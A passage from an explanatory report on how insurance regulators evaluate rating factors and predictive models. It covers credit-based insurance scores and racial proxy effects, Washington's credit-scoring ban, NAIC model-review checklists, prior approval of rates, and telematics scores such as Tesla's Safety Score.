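
low scores: 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 600 = 840 dollars

high scores: 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 600 = 680 dollars.

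Drivers with low credit scores cost 24 percent more to insure, but the score adds no information once the insurer accounts for age. A generalized linear model that included both factors would give the score a relativity of 1.00, meaning no change in premium. An insurer that surcharged young drivers and then added 24 percent for low scores would charge many of them twice for being young.

José Montemayor, the Texas insurance commissioner, suspected that credit scores worked this way. So in its second study, his department fitted generalized linear models to nearly 2 million vehicle-years of auto insurance (a vehicle-year is one car insured for one year) and more than 600,000 house-years (Texas Department of Insurance, 2005). The auto models included territory, driving record, discounts, and the driver's age, sex and marital status.

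The score still predicted how often customers had claims, at every insurer and for every coverage in the study. Claims for the worst-scoring tenth of customers were typically 1.5 to 2 times those for the best-scoring tenth, and controlling for other factors did not shrink the gap. In auto insurance, the score mattered about as much as territory or driving record. In the FTC's analysis, however, controlling for other factors, including claims with previous insurers, reduced the ratio for property damage liability from nearly 2 to 1.7.

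Montemayor told the governor and legislative leaders that he could have banned the credit score if it had proved to be a surrogate for an unlawful factor. Since it had not, he saw no legal basis for a ban, even though the score disadvantaged some racial groups more than others.

Whether a factor passes this test depends on what else is in the model. The FTC noted that insurers have trouble measuring mileage accurately, and that low scorers may put more miles on each car because more people share it. If so, reliable odometer readings would account for some of the score's effect. The effect may also fade with time. In the six months after the FTC's study period, the link between scores and collision claims was much flatter, perhaps because the scores were out of date.

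### Race and ethnicity

Insurers do not put race in their models, so a credit score could still be predictive after controlling for every other factor, but partly as a proxy for race. Missouri's insurance department was one of the first to look for racial gaps in the scores. Kabler (2004), in *Insurance-Based Credit Scores*, collected average scores by ZIP code from 12 companies for 1999 to 2001 and compared them with census data. On a scale where 100 is the best rank, he estimated an average of 57.3 for a ZIP code with no Black or Hispanic residents and 18.4 for one where every resident is Black or Hispanic. The lower figure is an extrapolation because Missouri has no ZIP code of the second kind, although several come within five percentage points.

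The gap between the poorest and richest ZIP codes was 12.8 points, much smaller than the racial gap of 38.9. The racial gap persisted after Kabler controlled for income, education, marital status and unemployment. He could not say why, but suggested limited access to credit as one possibility.

Kabler did not test whether scores predicted losses or how much they changed premiums. According to a critique carried by Claims Journal (2004), the governor wanted to ban credit scoring based on a study that ignored scoring's actuarial value and had no data on individual customers' ethnicity. Both criticisms of the study are accurate, though it could still show where low scores were concentrated. Maryland's regulator reviewed Missouri's work and several other studies and found too little data to decide whether scoring harmed minority or low-income customers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurer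 Credit Scoring Debate Heats Up* (2004).

Missouri officials then looked at prices and reported that drivers in areas with large minority populations commonly paid up to 250 percent of the rates elsewhere in the state. But they also found that losses generally explained the higher rates, according to Claims Journal's *Mo. Report Says Minorities, Low-Income Areas Still Face Hurdles* (2004).

Texas had better data on individuals. The state's insurance department matched policyholders with state driver records, which list race, and used a list of surnames to identify Hispanic customers. Depending on the insurer, Black customers' average scores were roughly 10 to 35 percent worse than white customers', and Hispanic customers' were 5 to 25 percent worse. At one auto insurer, Black customers made up 13 percent of drivers but about 33 percent of those in the worst range of scores and 2 percent of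 those in the best.

### How much of the score's effect is race

The FTC's database combined customers' credit scores and claims with race and ethnicity data from Social Security records. The FTC first predicted each customer's claims with and without the credit score. It then re-estimated the score's effect in a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. If the score had worked only as a stand-in for race or income, its effect would have disappeared in that model. The FTC used the new estimate to repeat the predictions without using race itself.

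| Group | Change in predicted cost from using scores | Same change, with the score's effect estimated alongside race, ethnicity and income |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The FTC attributed the difference between the columns to the score acting as a proxy. The difference is 1.1 percentage points for African Americans, or about a ninth of the increase, and 0.7 points for Hispanics, or a sixth. The FTC considered these effects small and found proportionally similar effects for three of the four other rating factors it tested, including how long a customer had been with the insurer.

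The FTC found no proxy effect for property damage liability and the largest for comprehensive coverage, where the lowest-scoring tenth cost 1.95 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth before the FTC controlled for race and 1.74 times as much afterward. The FTC advised caution about the comprehensive result because it lacked a good measure of local theft risk, so race may have been a proxy for neighborhood crime.

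These numbers are good evidence against the charge that credit scores are mainly a proxy for race. But a racial gap in prices remains, because nearly nine-tenths of the increase for African Americans persisted. The FTC also tried to build a score, choosing from 180 credit variables, that predicted claims well but had smaller gaps between groups. It failed, though it did not rule out that someone else could succeed.

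One of the FTC's five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented from the study because she distrusted the integrity of its data, insideARM reported. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) said the industry had handpicked the data. The insurers' policy records came from a database that their trade associations had commissioned for an earlier study. But the FTC checked the claims against a separate industry-wide database and found a similar pattern, and Texas officials, who demanded data directly from insurers, found a gap of about the same size. The age of the evidence is now a bigger problem, since defenders of credit scoring still cited the FTC in 2026, a quarter of a century after the policies it studied.

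### A rational explanation

The FTC reviewed several theories of why people with low credit scores have more claims. Careful people may both pay their bills on time and drive cautiously. Money trouble may distract drivers or lead them to claim for small damage that others would pay for themselves. People with low scores may also drive more miles per car or put off repairs.

The FTC could test the theory about repairs by comparing cars of different ages. If poor maintenance were the main reason, the score should matter much less for newer cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. In property damage liability, the lowest-scoring tenth cost insurers 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth among cars from 1992 or earlier, 1.64 times as much among cars from 1993 to 1996, and 1.68 times as much among newer cars. Maintenance could therefore explain only a little of the relationship.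 The FTC found too little evidence to choose among the other theories.

In 2020 the NAIC proposed in draft guidance that reviewers obtain a "rational explanation" for each variable in a model, a standard that requires more than correlation but less than proof of a cause. Shapo quotes the draft as defining this explanation as a "plausible narrative" that connects the variable with circumstances or behavior that contribute to losses, in terms an educated layperson would readily understand. The drafters hoped these explanations would help regulators defend their approvals in public and give them more confidence that a correlation was not a fluke.

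Credit scores would probably pass, because the theory about careful people is plausible and easy to follow. But several other theories are also plausible, and they cannot all be the main reason, so a reviewer who accepts a plausible theory may approve a factor for the wrong reason. The FTC's comparison of old and new cars suggests that reviewers could make better use of a theory by working out what else would be true if it were right, and then checking.

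### Demonstrated causation

A rule requiring proof of causation would exclude credit scores. Paying off a credit card can raise a person's score and lower the premium without changing how the person drives. At best, the score reflects something else, such as caution or financial stress, that does affect claims.

The same rule could also eliminate factors that almost everyone accepts. In 2002 the American Academy of Actuaries told the NAIC that past accidents do not cause future ones, although drivers who have had accidents are more likely as a group to have others. Insurers also use age partly because they cannot measure maturity. If regulators allowed only true causes, insurers would have to stop using age, which they can verify from a birth certificate, and guess at drivers' maturity instead.

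The Academy went further and declined to help the NAIC design a study of causation in credit scoring. It argued that any finding of causation is only a theory based on a strong statistical relationship. That is too pessimistic, because researchers can rule out some causes, as the FTC nearly did with maintenance, even if they can't prove which one is right.

### Whether the law requires a reason

Regulators were debating what evidence a rating factor must show long before insurers used credit scores. In the late 1970s, an NAIC task force proposed banning sex and marital status from auto rating. It said that correlation with losses was not enough and that regulators should also consider causality, reliability, social acceptability and incentive value. If those terms are read in their ordinary sense, credit scores would do badly. No one knows why they correlate with losses, credit reports contain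 errors, many people object to their use, and a surcharge for paying bills late gives no one a reason to drive more carefully. Annual mileage would do well on all four criteria if insurers could measure it accurately.

The NAIC's members rejected the proposal in 1979. Maryland's commissioner, who made the motion against it, objected that it would raise premiums for women and married people without actuarial justification. The task force itself had accepted that insurers could keep using sex and marital status until legislatures acted. California's 2026 proposal on marital status revives half of the task force's plan through regulation.

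The NAIC's draft guidance restarted the dispute. In March 2020 NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurance companies, argued that the draft "grafts causation onto state rating statutes", which require only a relationship to cost. Shapo made the same case at greater length, relying partly on the actuaries' professional standard, which lets them use a characteristic without establishing cause and effect. He considered the rational explanation a causation standard, despite the draft's statement that no one had to prove causation.

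That overstates what the draft said. A variable with no explanation might receive greater scrutiny, but it would not automatically fail. Shapo's complaint about vagueness is more convincing. The draft said variables should not be "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", and two reviewers could easily apply those words differently to the same factor.

Regulators do have reason to worry about relying on correlation alone. The Texas department treated a relationship as statistically significant if chance would produce one that strong less than 5 percent of the time. If an insurer tested 180 variables, as many as the FTC had, and none was related to claims, about nine would still pass (180 × 0.05). Testing those nine on new claims would expose most of them, more reliably than asking for an explanation would. But an explanation can help a regulator judge whether a genuine correlation will last when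 conditions change.

### What policymakers objected to

In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat used policymakers' resistance to credit scores in car insurance to examine the claim that data are fair to use because they predict. According to a summary in The Society Pages, policymakers objected when the results conflicted with their ideas of good and bad behavior, not because the scores were mysterious or confusing. Some wanted exceptions for people whose credit had suffered after events such as the death of a spouse.

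Such exceptions make little sense if only prediction matters, because a missed payment could predict claims equally well whether the customer was careless or grieving. Policymakers wanted to know the cause partly to decide whether the customer deserved to pay more, which none of the four evidence standards covers.

The public seems to think similarly. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat analyzed a nationally representative survey about the information that car insurers and lenders use, from credit scores to web browsing history. Respondents drew strong moral distinctions among types of data even when told that the data predicted claims or defaults. More evidence that credit scores are predictive is therefore unlikely to persuade people who object to them.

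Montemayor had reached much the same view in Texas. He found the score lawful and accurate, but told legislators that it might not be worth keeping if it would only "feed suspicion and divide us as Texans".

### Washington's ban

Montemayor also warned that a ban without a change in the law could lead to years of litigation. Washington state's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, still tried to impose such a ban. His department had already become stricter about evidence in 2019, when it began asking insurers for the formulas and factors in their credit models, citing a 17-year-old law on multivariate analysis, according to the R Street Institute's *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*. R Street objected that the department was changing a long-standing practice without a formal rule.

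In March 2021 Kreidler issued an emergency rule that barred insurers from using credit to price auto, home and renters policies. He argued that the pandemic had made credit records unreliable. A federal relief law had required lenders to keep reporting many borrowers as current after letting them postpone payments, so the records no longer meant what they had when insurers built their scores. He also expected scores to drop when the relief ended, especially among people of color. A factor that met the first two standards in old data could fail in new data because the meaning of the records had changed.

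Insurance trade groups sued, and in October 2021 Judge Indu Thomas of Thurston County Superior Court struck down the emergency rule on procedural grounds. In February 2022 Kreidler adopted a permanent rule, which was to last until three years after the pandemic emergency ended. Thomas overturned it in August, ruling that Kreidler had exceeded his authority because the legislature had specifically allowed insurers to use credit history. The California court that upheld the use of marital status in *Ison v. Lara* also gave a specific permission priority over a more general law.

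In *Pricing Protection* (2024), the economists Joshua Blonz, Mallick Hossain and Joakim Weill found that the ban considerably weakened the relationship between homeowners' credit scores and their premiums. People with weak credit paid less relative to people with strong credit than before.

The FTC's auto data give a rough idea of how many people would gain and lose if insurers stopped using credit scores. Using scores lowered predicted costs for 59 percent of customers, by a median of 13 percent, and raised them for the other 41 percent, by a median of 16 percent. Without scores, a typical customer in the larger group would pay about 15 percent more, and one in the smaller group about 14 percent less. The FTC thought its figures probably overstated the effect at the time, because insurers did not yet apply scores to every customer.

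### Credit scores in home insurance

The link between credit and claims is harder to explain in home insurance, because a person's credit has no effect on the weather that causes some claims. Credit could still be related to how well people maintain their roofs or how readily they file claims. In the Texas department's home insurance models, credit ranked fourth among the factors that predicted how often customers had claims, behind territory, the age of the house and the deductible. When the department excluded weather and water damage, credit ranked first. The department declined to draw firm conclusions from these rankings because mold claims and a few very large losses had distorted the data.

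Blonz and his coauthors linked home insurance policies to mortgage records and estimates of disaster risk. They found that homeowners with low credit scores paid 24 percent more than those with high scores for the same coverage, and that credit affected premiums about as much as disaster risk did.

In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Ayanna Pressley and 18 other Democrats in Congress questioned USAA, State Farm, Progressive, Liberty Mutual, Farmers and Allstate about their use of credit in home insurance (Davidson, 2026, *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers’ use of credit scores*). The lawmakers accused insurers of concealing credit's role in rate increases by blaming climate disasters alone.

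An insurer could truthfully attribute a premium increase to the weather without mentioning that the increase is larger for people with weak credit. Suppose one homeowner pays $2,000 and another, who differs only in having weak credit, pays $2,800. If storms push the base rate up by 30 percent, the first pays $600 more and the second pays $840 more, although the insurer has not changed the credit factor.

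## Requiring a filing and examining the model

Texas officials had data on about 2 million policies when they studied credit scores, but a reviewer handling an ordinary rate filing may have 30 days to respond and only the documents the insurer sends. Many state insurance departments employ no actuaries and have little money to hire outside ones.

State regulators wrote shared guidance for reviewing models in the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper that the association's full membership adopted in April 2021. The paper does not change any state's law. It explains how reviewers can check whether a model's prices follow costs and comply with the rules, and urges them to accept lawful new models, keep them confidential and decide promptly.

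### Four levels of information

The white paper's appendix on generalized linear models (GLMs) is a long list of items a reviewer might request. Each has a level from 1 to 4, so that reviewers don't request every item for a simple filing.

| Level | When the reviewer needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin a review | Data sources; the vendor and variables behind any score; treatment of missing data; how the insurer chose its variables; validation results |
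| 2 | To continue, except with the simplest models | Which states the data came from; adjustments for inflation and very large claims; the formula with every coefficient |
| 3 | When the first two levels leave concerns unresolved | Treatment of outliers; correlations among the variables; a rational explanation for each variable |
| 4 | When the reviewer still has serious concerns | A comparison of the insurer's data with outside reports; data before and after cleaning; variables that the insurer considered and dropped |

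The NAIC estimated that insurers should already have more than half of this information in their records. About a quarter would take a little analysis to produce, and the remaining quarter would take more.

Many of the questions are about relevance. A model built on claims from across the country may fit one state badly, so the insurer should explain why its data represent the state where it is filing. If an insurer used theft or murder statistics to predict wind damage, the reviewer would ask why.

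Questions about adjustments can matter just as much. Suppose a group of 100 cars normally has $60,000 of claims a year, or $600 per car, and one crash adds $1 million, raising the average to $10,600. If the insurer caps the crash at $100,000, the average is $1,600, and the insurer spreads the other $900,000 over all its customers. Both averages come from the same claims, so a reviewer who doesn't know the size of the cap can't judge the group's price.

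The list of dropped variables is at Level 4, although a reviewer may need it to interpret the statistics at Level 1. One of those statistics is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong as the one in the data. The NAIC gives the example of an insurer that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. If the variables were independent and none had a real connection to claims, the insurer would still have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one result that strong, compared with 0.1 percent if it had tested only one variable.

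A reviewer can get part of the answer earlier by asking how many variables the insurer started with. The full list of starting variables may also show that the insurer, for reasons unrelated to cost, dropped some that predict claims well, which can be a sign of price optimization.

### Testing the model on other claims

A complicated enough model will fit past claims closely, including the part that was due to chance. Insurers therefore build the model on some of their records and compare its predictions with the claims in the rest.

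They often show the result in a lift chart, which sorts the set-aside policies by predicted cost and divides them into equal groups. Here is an invented example with three groups.

| Group | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest third | $400 | $500 |
| Middle third | $800 | $850 |
| Costliest third | $1,400 | $1,250 |

This model ranks customers correctly and predicts the right total, but it exaggerates the differences between them. The most costly group would pay $150 too much. A reviewer who checked only the total or only the ranking would miss this error.

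The reviewer should also ask whether the modelers looked at the set-aside records before they had finished the model. If they tried 20 versions and kept the one that did best on those records, the records no longer provide an independent test. Some states also want a test that uses only their own policies, but in a small state some groups may have too few claims for a clear result.

### Two coefficients

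Suppose a GLM for auto claims contains two yes-or-no variables, A and B. For each one the software reports a coefficient and a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of policies to another. An approximate 95 percent interval for the relativity is

e^(coefficient − 1.96 × standard error) to e^(coefficient + 1.96 × standard error)

| | Variable A | Variable B |
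|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Relativity | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 95 percent interval | 1.09 to 1.32 | 0.96 to 1.17 |
| p-value | 0.0003 | 0.23 |

The evidence for A is strong, since even the bottom of the interval is a 9 percent surcharge. The size of the surcharge is much less certain. On a base rate of $800, the interval runs from about $70 to about $255 a year.

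A reviewer would first ask how many variables the insurer tested, because the best of 1,000 useless variables would have a p-value this low about 27 percent of the time. The reviewer would also check whether A predicts claims in the set-aside records, and whether another variable already measures the same thing. The reviewer would then compare the relativity the insurer proposes to charge with the indicated 1.20. A proposed relativity of 1.35 would be 12.5 percent higher, and the NAIC, in its current checklist, tells insurers to highlight any gap larger than 10 percent.

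For B, the data are compatible with a 4 percent discount, no effect, or a 17 percent surcharge. The NAIC advises reviewers to question p-values above 5 percent, but says reasonable business judgment can sometimes justify them. The reviewer would ask how many policies are in the category and why the insurer wants to charge for it now.

The insurer may have a good answer. If B is the middle band of a mileage factor, and the bands on either side have well-supported relativities of 1.00 and 1.12, then 1.06 fits the pattern, and setting it to 1.00 would create an odd jump between the middle band and the next. If B is an unfamiliar variable from a data vendor, the insurer has a weaker case. The p-value doesn't prove that B has no effect in either case. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so the same estimate from 2.7 times as many policies would pass the 5 percent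 test.

### A score as a model within the model

When one of a model's variables is a credit or telematics score, the NAIC classes the score as a sub-model and advises reviewers to examine it in the same way as the model that uses it. At Level 1, the insurer supplies the vendor's name and the score's version, input variables and data source. It also names someone who can put the regulator in touch with an expert at the vendor. The white paper notes that filings often give too little support for the weights inside such scores.

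If the state has already approved the score, the reviewer may be able to do less. But the reviewer should confirm that the version is the one the state approved, and that the earlier decision hasn't been undermined by a change in the law or by later claims.

Double counting is a particular danger. Suppose high-mileage drivers cost 15 percent more to insure, and a telematics score that includes mileage already charges them 10 percent more. If the insurer estimates a separate mileage factor without taking the score into account, that factor will be 1.15, and these drivers will pay

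1.10 × 1.15 = 1.265

or 26.5 percent more. If the insurer estimates the mileage factor with the score already in the model, the factor falls to about 1.045 and the total is right. Each model looks accurate on its own, so the reviewer has to ask how the insurer combined them.

### Customers with missing data

A rating plan also needs a price for customers when the insurer is missing some of their information. In November 2025, Michael McKenney of the Pennsylvania Insurance Department told other regulators that some insurers put customers in an "unknown" category because of a misspelled name or an outage at a data vendor (minutes in NAIC, *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting*, 2025). In one filing, the vendor had no score for 45 percent of the policies. In another, the rate for an unknown territory was more than 1,000 percent higher than for a known one, and Pennsylvania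 raised the problem three times before the insurer removed it.

According to the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), a set of meeting papers, Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov described an older credit-based plan. It had a relativity of 0.95 for people without a foreclosure, 1.10 for people with one and 5.0 for people whose record was missing. If the people with missing records were a mixture of the other two groups, their relativity would be between 0.95 and 1.10.

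Even a relativity of 1.00 can be a hidden surcharge. Suppose half of an insurer's customers qualify for a new discount, with a relativity of 0.80, and the other half stay at 1.00. To collect the same total, the insurer raises its base rate from $800 to about $889. A customer with missing data who gets a relativity of 1.00 now pays $889, the same as someone who failed to qualify. McKenney recommended using the average relativity instead, here 0.90, which would keep that customer's price at $800.

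Roosevelt Mosley, an actuary invited to speak by the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), an insurers' trade group, replied that data are not always missing at random. For example, records may be unavailable for old vehicles, and those vehicles may have different costs. He also argued that if a quarter of customers lack data on a variable, dropping it would make prices less accurate for the other three-quarters. McKenney answered that the remaining quarter would be rated inaccurately. Mosley's argument is strongest when the insurer can show that customers with missing data have different claims. It does not apply when data are missing because of a vendor's outage, which has nothing to do with the customer.

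### Models without p-values

The first version of the white paper gave detailed guidance only for GLMs. The NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* extends it to penalized regression, which is a GLM with a penalty for large coefficients. In one common form, called the lasso, the software minimizes

misfit to past claims + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary GLM.

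In a simple case, with unrelated variables and equally precise estimates, the lasso moves every coefficient the same distance toward zero, stopping at zero. If that distance is 0.08, the coefficient for variable A falls from 0.18 to 0.10, a relativity of 1.11, and variable B drops out of the plan. If the distance is 0.04, A gets a relativity of 1.15 and B gets 1.02. Whether customers pay a surcharge for B therefore depends on a number most of them would never hear about, so the reviewer should ask how the insurer chose it and why an ordinary GLM would not be adequate. In a variant called lasso credibility, the penalty pulls estimates toward a chosen benchmark instead of zero, so the reviewer also needs to see the benchmark.

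When a penalized model produces no p-values, the checklists that regulators revised in 2025 let the insurer show in other ways that the coefficients are stable. It can refit the model on at least 100 random resamples of the data, on 10 or 20 overlapping subsets, or on five or more different time periods. It can also fit an ordinary GLM with the same variables and report those p-values. This option is the weakest if the insurer fits both models to the same data, because the lasso has already selected the variables that look strong in those data.

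An additive model replaces a single coefficient with a curve, so the predicted cost can fall as drivers leave their twenties and rise again in old age. The reviewer examines the shape of each curve, how many bends the modeler allowed, and whether the other curves could nearly reproduce it.

Random forests and boosted trees have no coefficients to review. A decision tree sorts customers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they drive more than 12,000 miles a year, and predicts a cost for each final group. A random forest averages many trees built on random samples of the data. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Under the NAIC's checklist, the insurer must provide the main settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, and evidence that the model's errors shrink as it adds trees. It must also rank the variables by importance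 and plot each one's effect.

One such plot, the partial dependence plot, shows how the average prediction changes when a single variable is changed for every customer. The average can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a variable raises the predicted cost of city drivers from $800 to $960 and lowers that of rural drivers from $800 to $640. If the groups are the same size, the average stays at $800 and the plot is flat, although the variable changes every driver's predicted cost by $160. Reviewers can catch this by looking at individual predictions or by pricing sample customers who differ only in that variable.

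APCIA objected that parts of the draft checklist made no sense for these models. No tree in a new model corresponds to a particular tree in the old one, so an insurer cannot list "current" and "proposed" factors side by side as it would for a GLM. The trade group also doubted that reviewers would learn anything from hundreds or thousands of tree diagrams. The diagrams do seem unlikely to help reviewers understand the model, but a complete record of the trees lets an auditor later confirm that the insurer charged what the model predicted. Under the checklist, reviewers may sometimes need such a record.

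When a neural network rates the condition of roofs from aerial photographs, reviewers also ask who labeled the training images, how often the labelers agreed, how old the photographs are, and whether anyone compared the results with an actual roof inspection. They request ten example images of each kind of mistake the model made, marked to show which parts of the image drove the result. These images are among the few documents in a filing that would show if the model had rated a homeowner's roof poorly because of a shadow.

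### Whose premiums would change

A model can pass all these tests and still sharply change some customers' premiums. The white paper advises reviewers to look at premium disruption, meaning how much each policyholder's price would change, and at how the insurer could explain the changes to customers. The newer checklists call for a chart of the changes in steps of 5 percent, descriptions of the customers with the largest increases and decreases, and full calculations for ten sample customers.

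Suppose a new model lowers premiums by 5 percent for 60 percent of customers, raises them by 4 percent for 30 percent, and raises them by 18 percent for the remaining 10 percent. If all of them pay the same now, the average change is zero:

0.6 × (−5) + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 18 = 0.

The reviewer would want to know who is in the last group. If the insurer limits increases to 10 percent a year, those customers will reach the full 18 percent increase at their second renewal, so the checklist includes the changes both with and without the limit.

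### The NAIC's review team

A state that lacks the expertise to examine models can ask the NAIC's model review team for help. The state first signs an agreement that lets the team see its filings. The service is free, and some states sign only in case their own modeling expert resigns.

A June 2025 draft of the team's manual describes the steps. The state collects the insurer's documents and checks a shared database for an earlier review of the model. If there is none, the state requests a review, and the team replies within two business days with a date. The team sends its report to the state, which decides what to ask the insurer. The team aims to examine the answers within 30 days of receiving them, and the state arranges a call with the insurer if important questions remain. The finished report goes into the database for regulators in the other participating states.

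Regulators rationed these reviews because of demand. The NAIC's draft limited the team's work to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, with exceptions such as an innovative model from a smaller company. Each state could have at most two new models reviewed a month. The team would reserve at least four places a month for states whose laws require a quick response, often within 30 days.

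Insurers criticized the draft. APCIA argued that size is a poor guide to risk, because large companies can afford better modelers, and suggested considering complaint rates or the quality of internal controls instead. But a mistake by a large insurer affects more people, and a report on a model used in many states saves more regulators from repeating the work. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, wanted to remove the request for a rational explanation of each variable, but the NAIC's staff refused.

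The task force responsible for the manual adopted a revised version on November 4, 2025, with no votes against and one abstention. The revised checklists sort information into "essential" and "sometimes needed", a simpler scheme than the white paper's four levels. They also let insurers use several kinds of evidence other than a p-value to show that a GLM variable matters, which addresses one of APCIA's complaints.

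The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) describes the team's reports as working papers for state regulators. The reports do not cover disparate impact, and the white paper leaves guidance on disparate impact and on stand-ins for protected groups for later. Reviewers are supposed to ask whether an insurer checked outside data for an "obvious correlation to protected classes", but a variable could pass that check and still contribute to a large gap between groups when combined with other variables. A state that wants to find such gaps has to test for them itself.

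### Review before use and review afterward

The same questions are useful whether or not an insurer needs prior approval for its rates. Where it doesn't, a regulator might ask them after the rates take effect, or during a market conduct examination, an inspection of how a company treats its customers. Reviewing later lets the regulator compare the model's predictions with the claims that followed, but by then customers have already paid those rates.

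Suppose an insurer applies a relativity of 1.20 to a base rate of $800 for 100,000 customers when the relativity should be 1.10. It overcharges them by $8 million a year. If the regulator discovers the error after two years, the insurer owes $16 million in refunds, some of it to people who have since moved or changed companies.

New York is moving from flex rating to prior approval for auto insurance. Under flex rating, insurers could raise their average rates by up to 5 percent without approval, whether in one increase or two combined, according to Insurance Journal. Some customers' premiums could still rise by much more than 5 percent. If ten customers pay the same premium, and one has a 50 percent increase while the other nine have none, the average increase is 5 percent.

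The state's September proposal also called for insurers to explain rate changes to policyholders. It came out of a reform package that also bars auto insurers from basing rates on home ownership, occupation, education or ZIP code, and requires them to return excess profits. The bans and the approval requirement reinforce each other, because the department can look for a forbidden factor before anyone pays a rate based on it.

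### Costs and benefits of prior approval

Delay is the most common complaint. An insurer that collects $600 million a year and needs 8 percent more to cover its costs loses $4 million for every month it waits. Delay can also hurt customers whose premiums would fall under the new plan. NAMIC told the NAIC that, in its members' experience, the review team was generally slower than the states' own reviewers, but it gave no figures. Allstate was friendlier and mainly asked for earlier conversations in which its staff could answer questions, which might avoid a round of written objections.

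Short staffing causes some of the delay and also makes the quality of review uneven. George Bradner of Connecticut's insurance department said some states were catching problems with "unknown" categories while others lacked the manpower. The same rating plan could therefore lose a bad factor in one state and keep it in another. In late 2025 the NAIC introduced a 23-part course on GLM filings for regulators, including non-actuaries. It has also worked on using AI to review GLMs, according to an August 2026 account by NAMIC. AI could speed up routine checks, such as comparing indicated and selected relativities, and leave regulators more time for questions that need judgment.

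Trade secrecy is harder to resolve. Insurers say a filed model may contain valuable secrets. Each state decides which parts of a filing become public, and NAMIC wanted stronger guarantees of confidentiality because state laws vary. The team's reports are for regulators only, and the NAIC does not publish a list of participating states. Allstate asked to see the reports on its own models and to be told when the team was reviewing one, so that it could correct problems in later filings.

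Allstate's request seems reasonable, since telling a company what is wrong with its own model reveals no one else's secrets. But if the whole filing were secret, outsiders could not check the regulators' reasoning or catch a mistake. Journalists needed the filing's records to find that Allstate's 2013 Maryland plan, which regulators had rejected, would have withheld rate reductions from some customers.

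An insurer that cannot get the rates it wants may stop selling, and a state that refuses a higher rate usually cannot make the company take new customers at the old one. In May 2023 State Farm stopped accepting new applications for home insurance in California, a prior-approval state, citing construction costs, catastrophe risk and the price of reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Slow approval of higher rates would make each of those problems worse. In Illinois, where regulators could not object to its rates, State Farm stayed and raised home premiums by 27 percent. The two states face different disasters, so the comparison is imperfect, but it illustrates the choice regulators fear between higher premiums and fewer companies willing to sell.

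The Pennsylvania filings are direct evidence that review catches bad prices before customers pay them. No one seems to have counted how often this happens, or how many errors get through. In a draft paper on home insurance, which NAMIC summarized, regulators also argue that state review helps prevent customers in one state from paying for another state's disasters. But the paper also credits competition and actuarial standards, so it does not show how much review contributes.

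These costs arise mostly when insurers request rate increases, while many of the benefits come from examining new factors and models. A state could decide quickly on an increase that applies equally to everyone and take longer over a new model. The checklists already distinguish a new model from a "refresh", in which the insurer updates a previously filed model without changing its data sources, variables or modeling assumptions. NAMIC complained that the distinction was unclear. Even a true refresh can change prices a lot, as when new claims data raise a relativity from 1.06 to 1.20. A state that reviews refreshes faster would therefore still need to see whose premiums change.

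## Reviewing scores built from monitored behavior: telematics

Unlike a credit-based insurance score, which uses records that lenders keep for their own purposes, a telematics score uses measurements that an insurer, vendor or carmaker takes while someone drives. A reviewer who examines only the rating model will miss errors in those measurements and won't learn whether the driver agreed to be monitored.

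### From sensor readings to a score

Software turns readings from a phone, plug-in device or car into events. A sudden loss of speed is recorded as a hard brake, and a trip at 2 AM as night driving. A phone app can also count phone use, such as unlocking the screen while the car is moving. A formula combines the events into a score, and the rating plan gives each range of scores a relativity, which produces the discount or surcharge.

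Insurers seldom show customers the formula. Tesla, which insures its own cars in about a dozen states, is an exception. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* has detailed definitions for version 2.2 of the company's score, from 2025. The car registers hard braking when it loses more than 6.7 mph in one second, a deceleration of 0.3g. The score doesn't use the number of hard brakes, however. It uses a ratio:

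hard braking = time spent braking harder than 0.3g ÷ time spent braking harder than 0.1g

Suppose two people each brake hard for 10 seconds a month. One brakes above the lower threshold for 1,000 seconds, so her ratio is 1 percent. The other plans ahead and brakes above it for only 200 seconds, so his ratio is 5 percent. Version 2.2 predicts 2.3 times as many collisions for him, although the only difference is that he brakes less. The ratio may still predict collisions well on average, but a reviewer would want to see how well it works for people who rarely brake.

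The definition of speeding is also narrower than the usual one. It covers only driving above 85 mph, or 20 percent faster than a nearby car ahead that is going more than 25 mph, so it does not include driving at 60 mph on an empty residential street.

### Two drivers under Tesla's formula

The current formula, version 3.0, appears in Tesla's *Safety Score*. The company fitted it to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving. It first predicts the number of collisions per million miles, here with rounded coefficients:

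predicted collisions = 0.3278 × 1.2590^H × 1.0078^T × 1.0019^F × 1.0301^N × 1.0398^S × 1.0110^U × 1.1810^D

H, T, F, N, S and U are percentages for hard braking, aggressive turning, unsafe following, late-night driving, speeding and driving without a seat belt. D is 1 if the car shut off its driver-assistance software because the driver ignored warnings, and 0 otherwise. The factors multiply, as in an ordinary rating plan. A second formula converts the prediction to a scale on which 100 is best:

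score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions

The two invented drivers below always wear seat belts, never speed and never ignore the warnings.

| | Day driver | Night driver |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 2% | 1% |
| Aggressive turning | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe following | 10% | 10% |
| Late-night driving | 0% | 10% |
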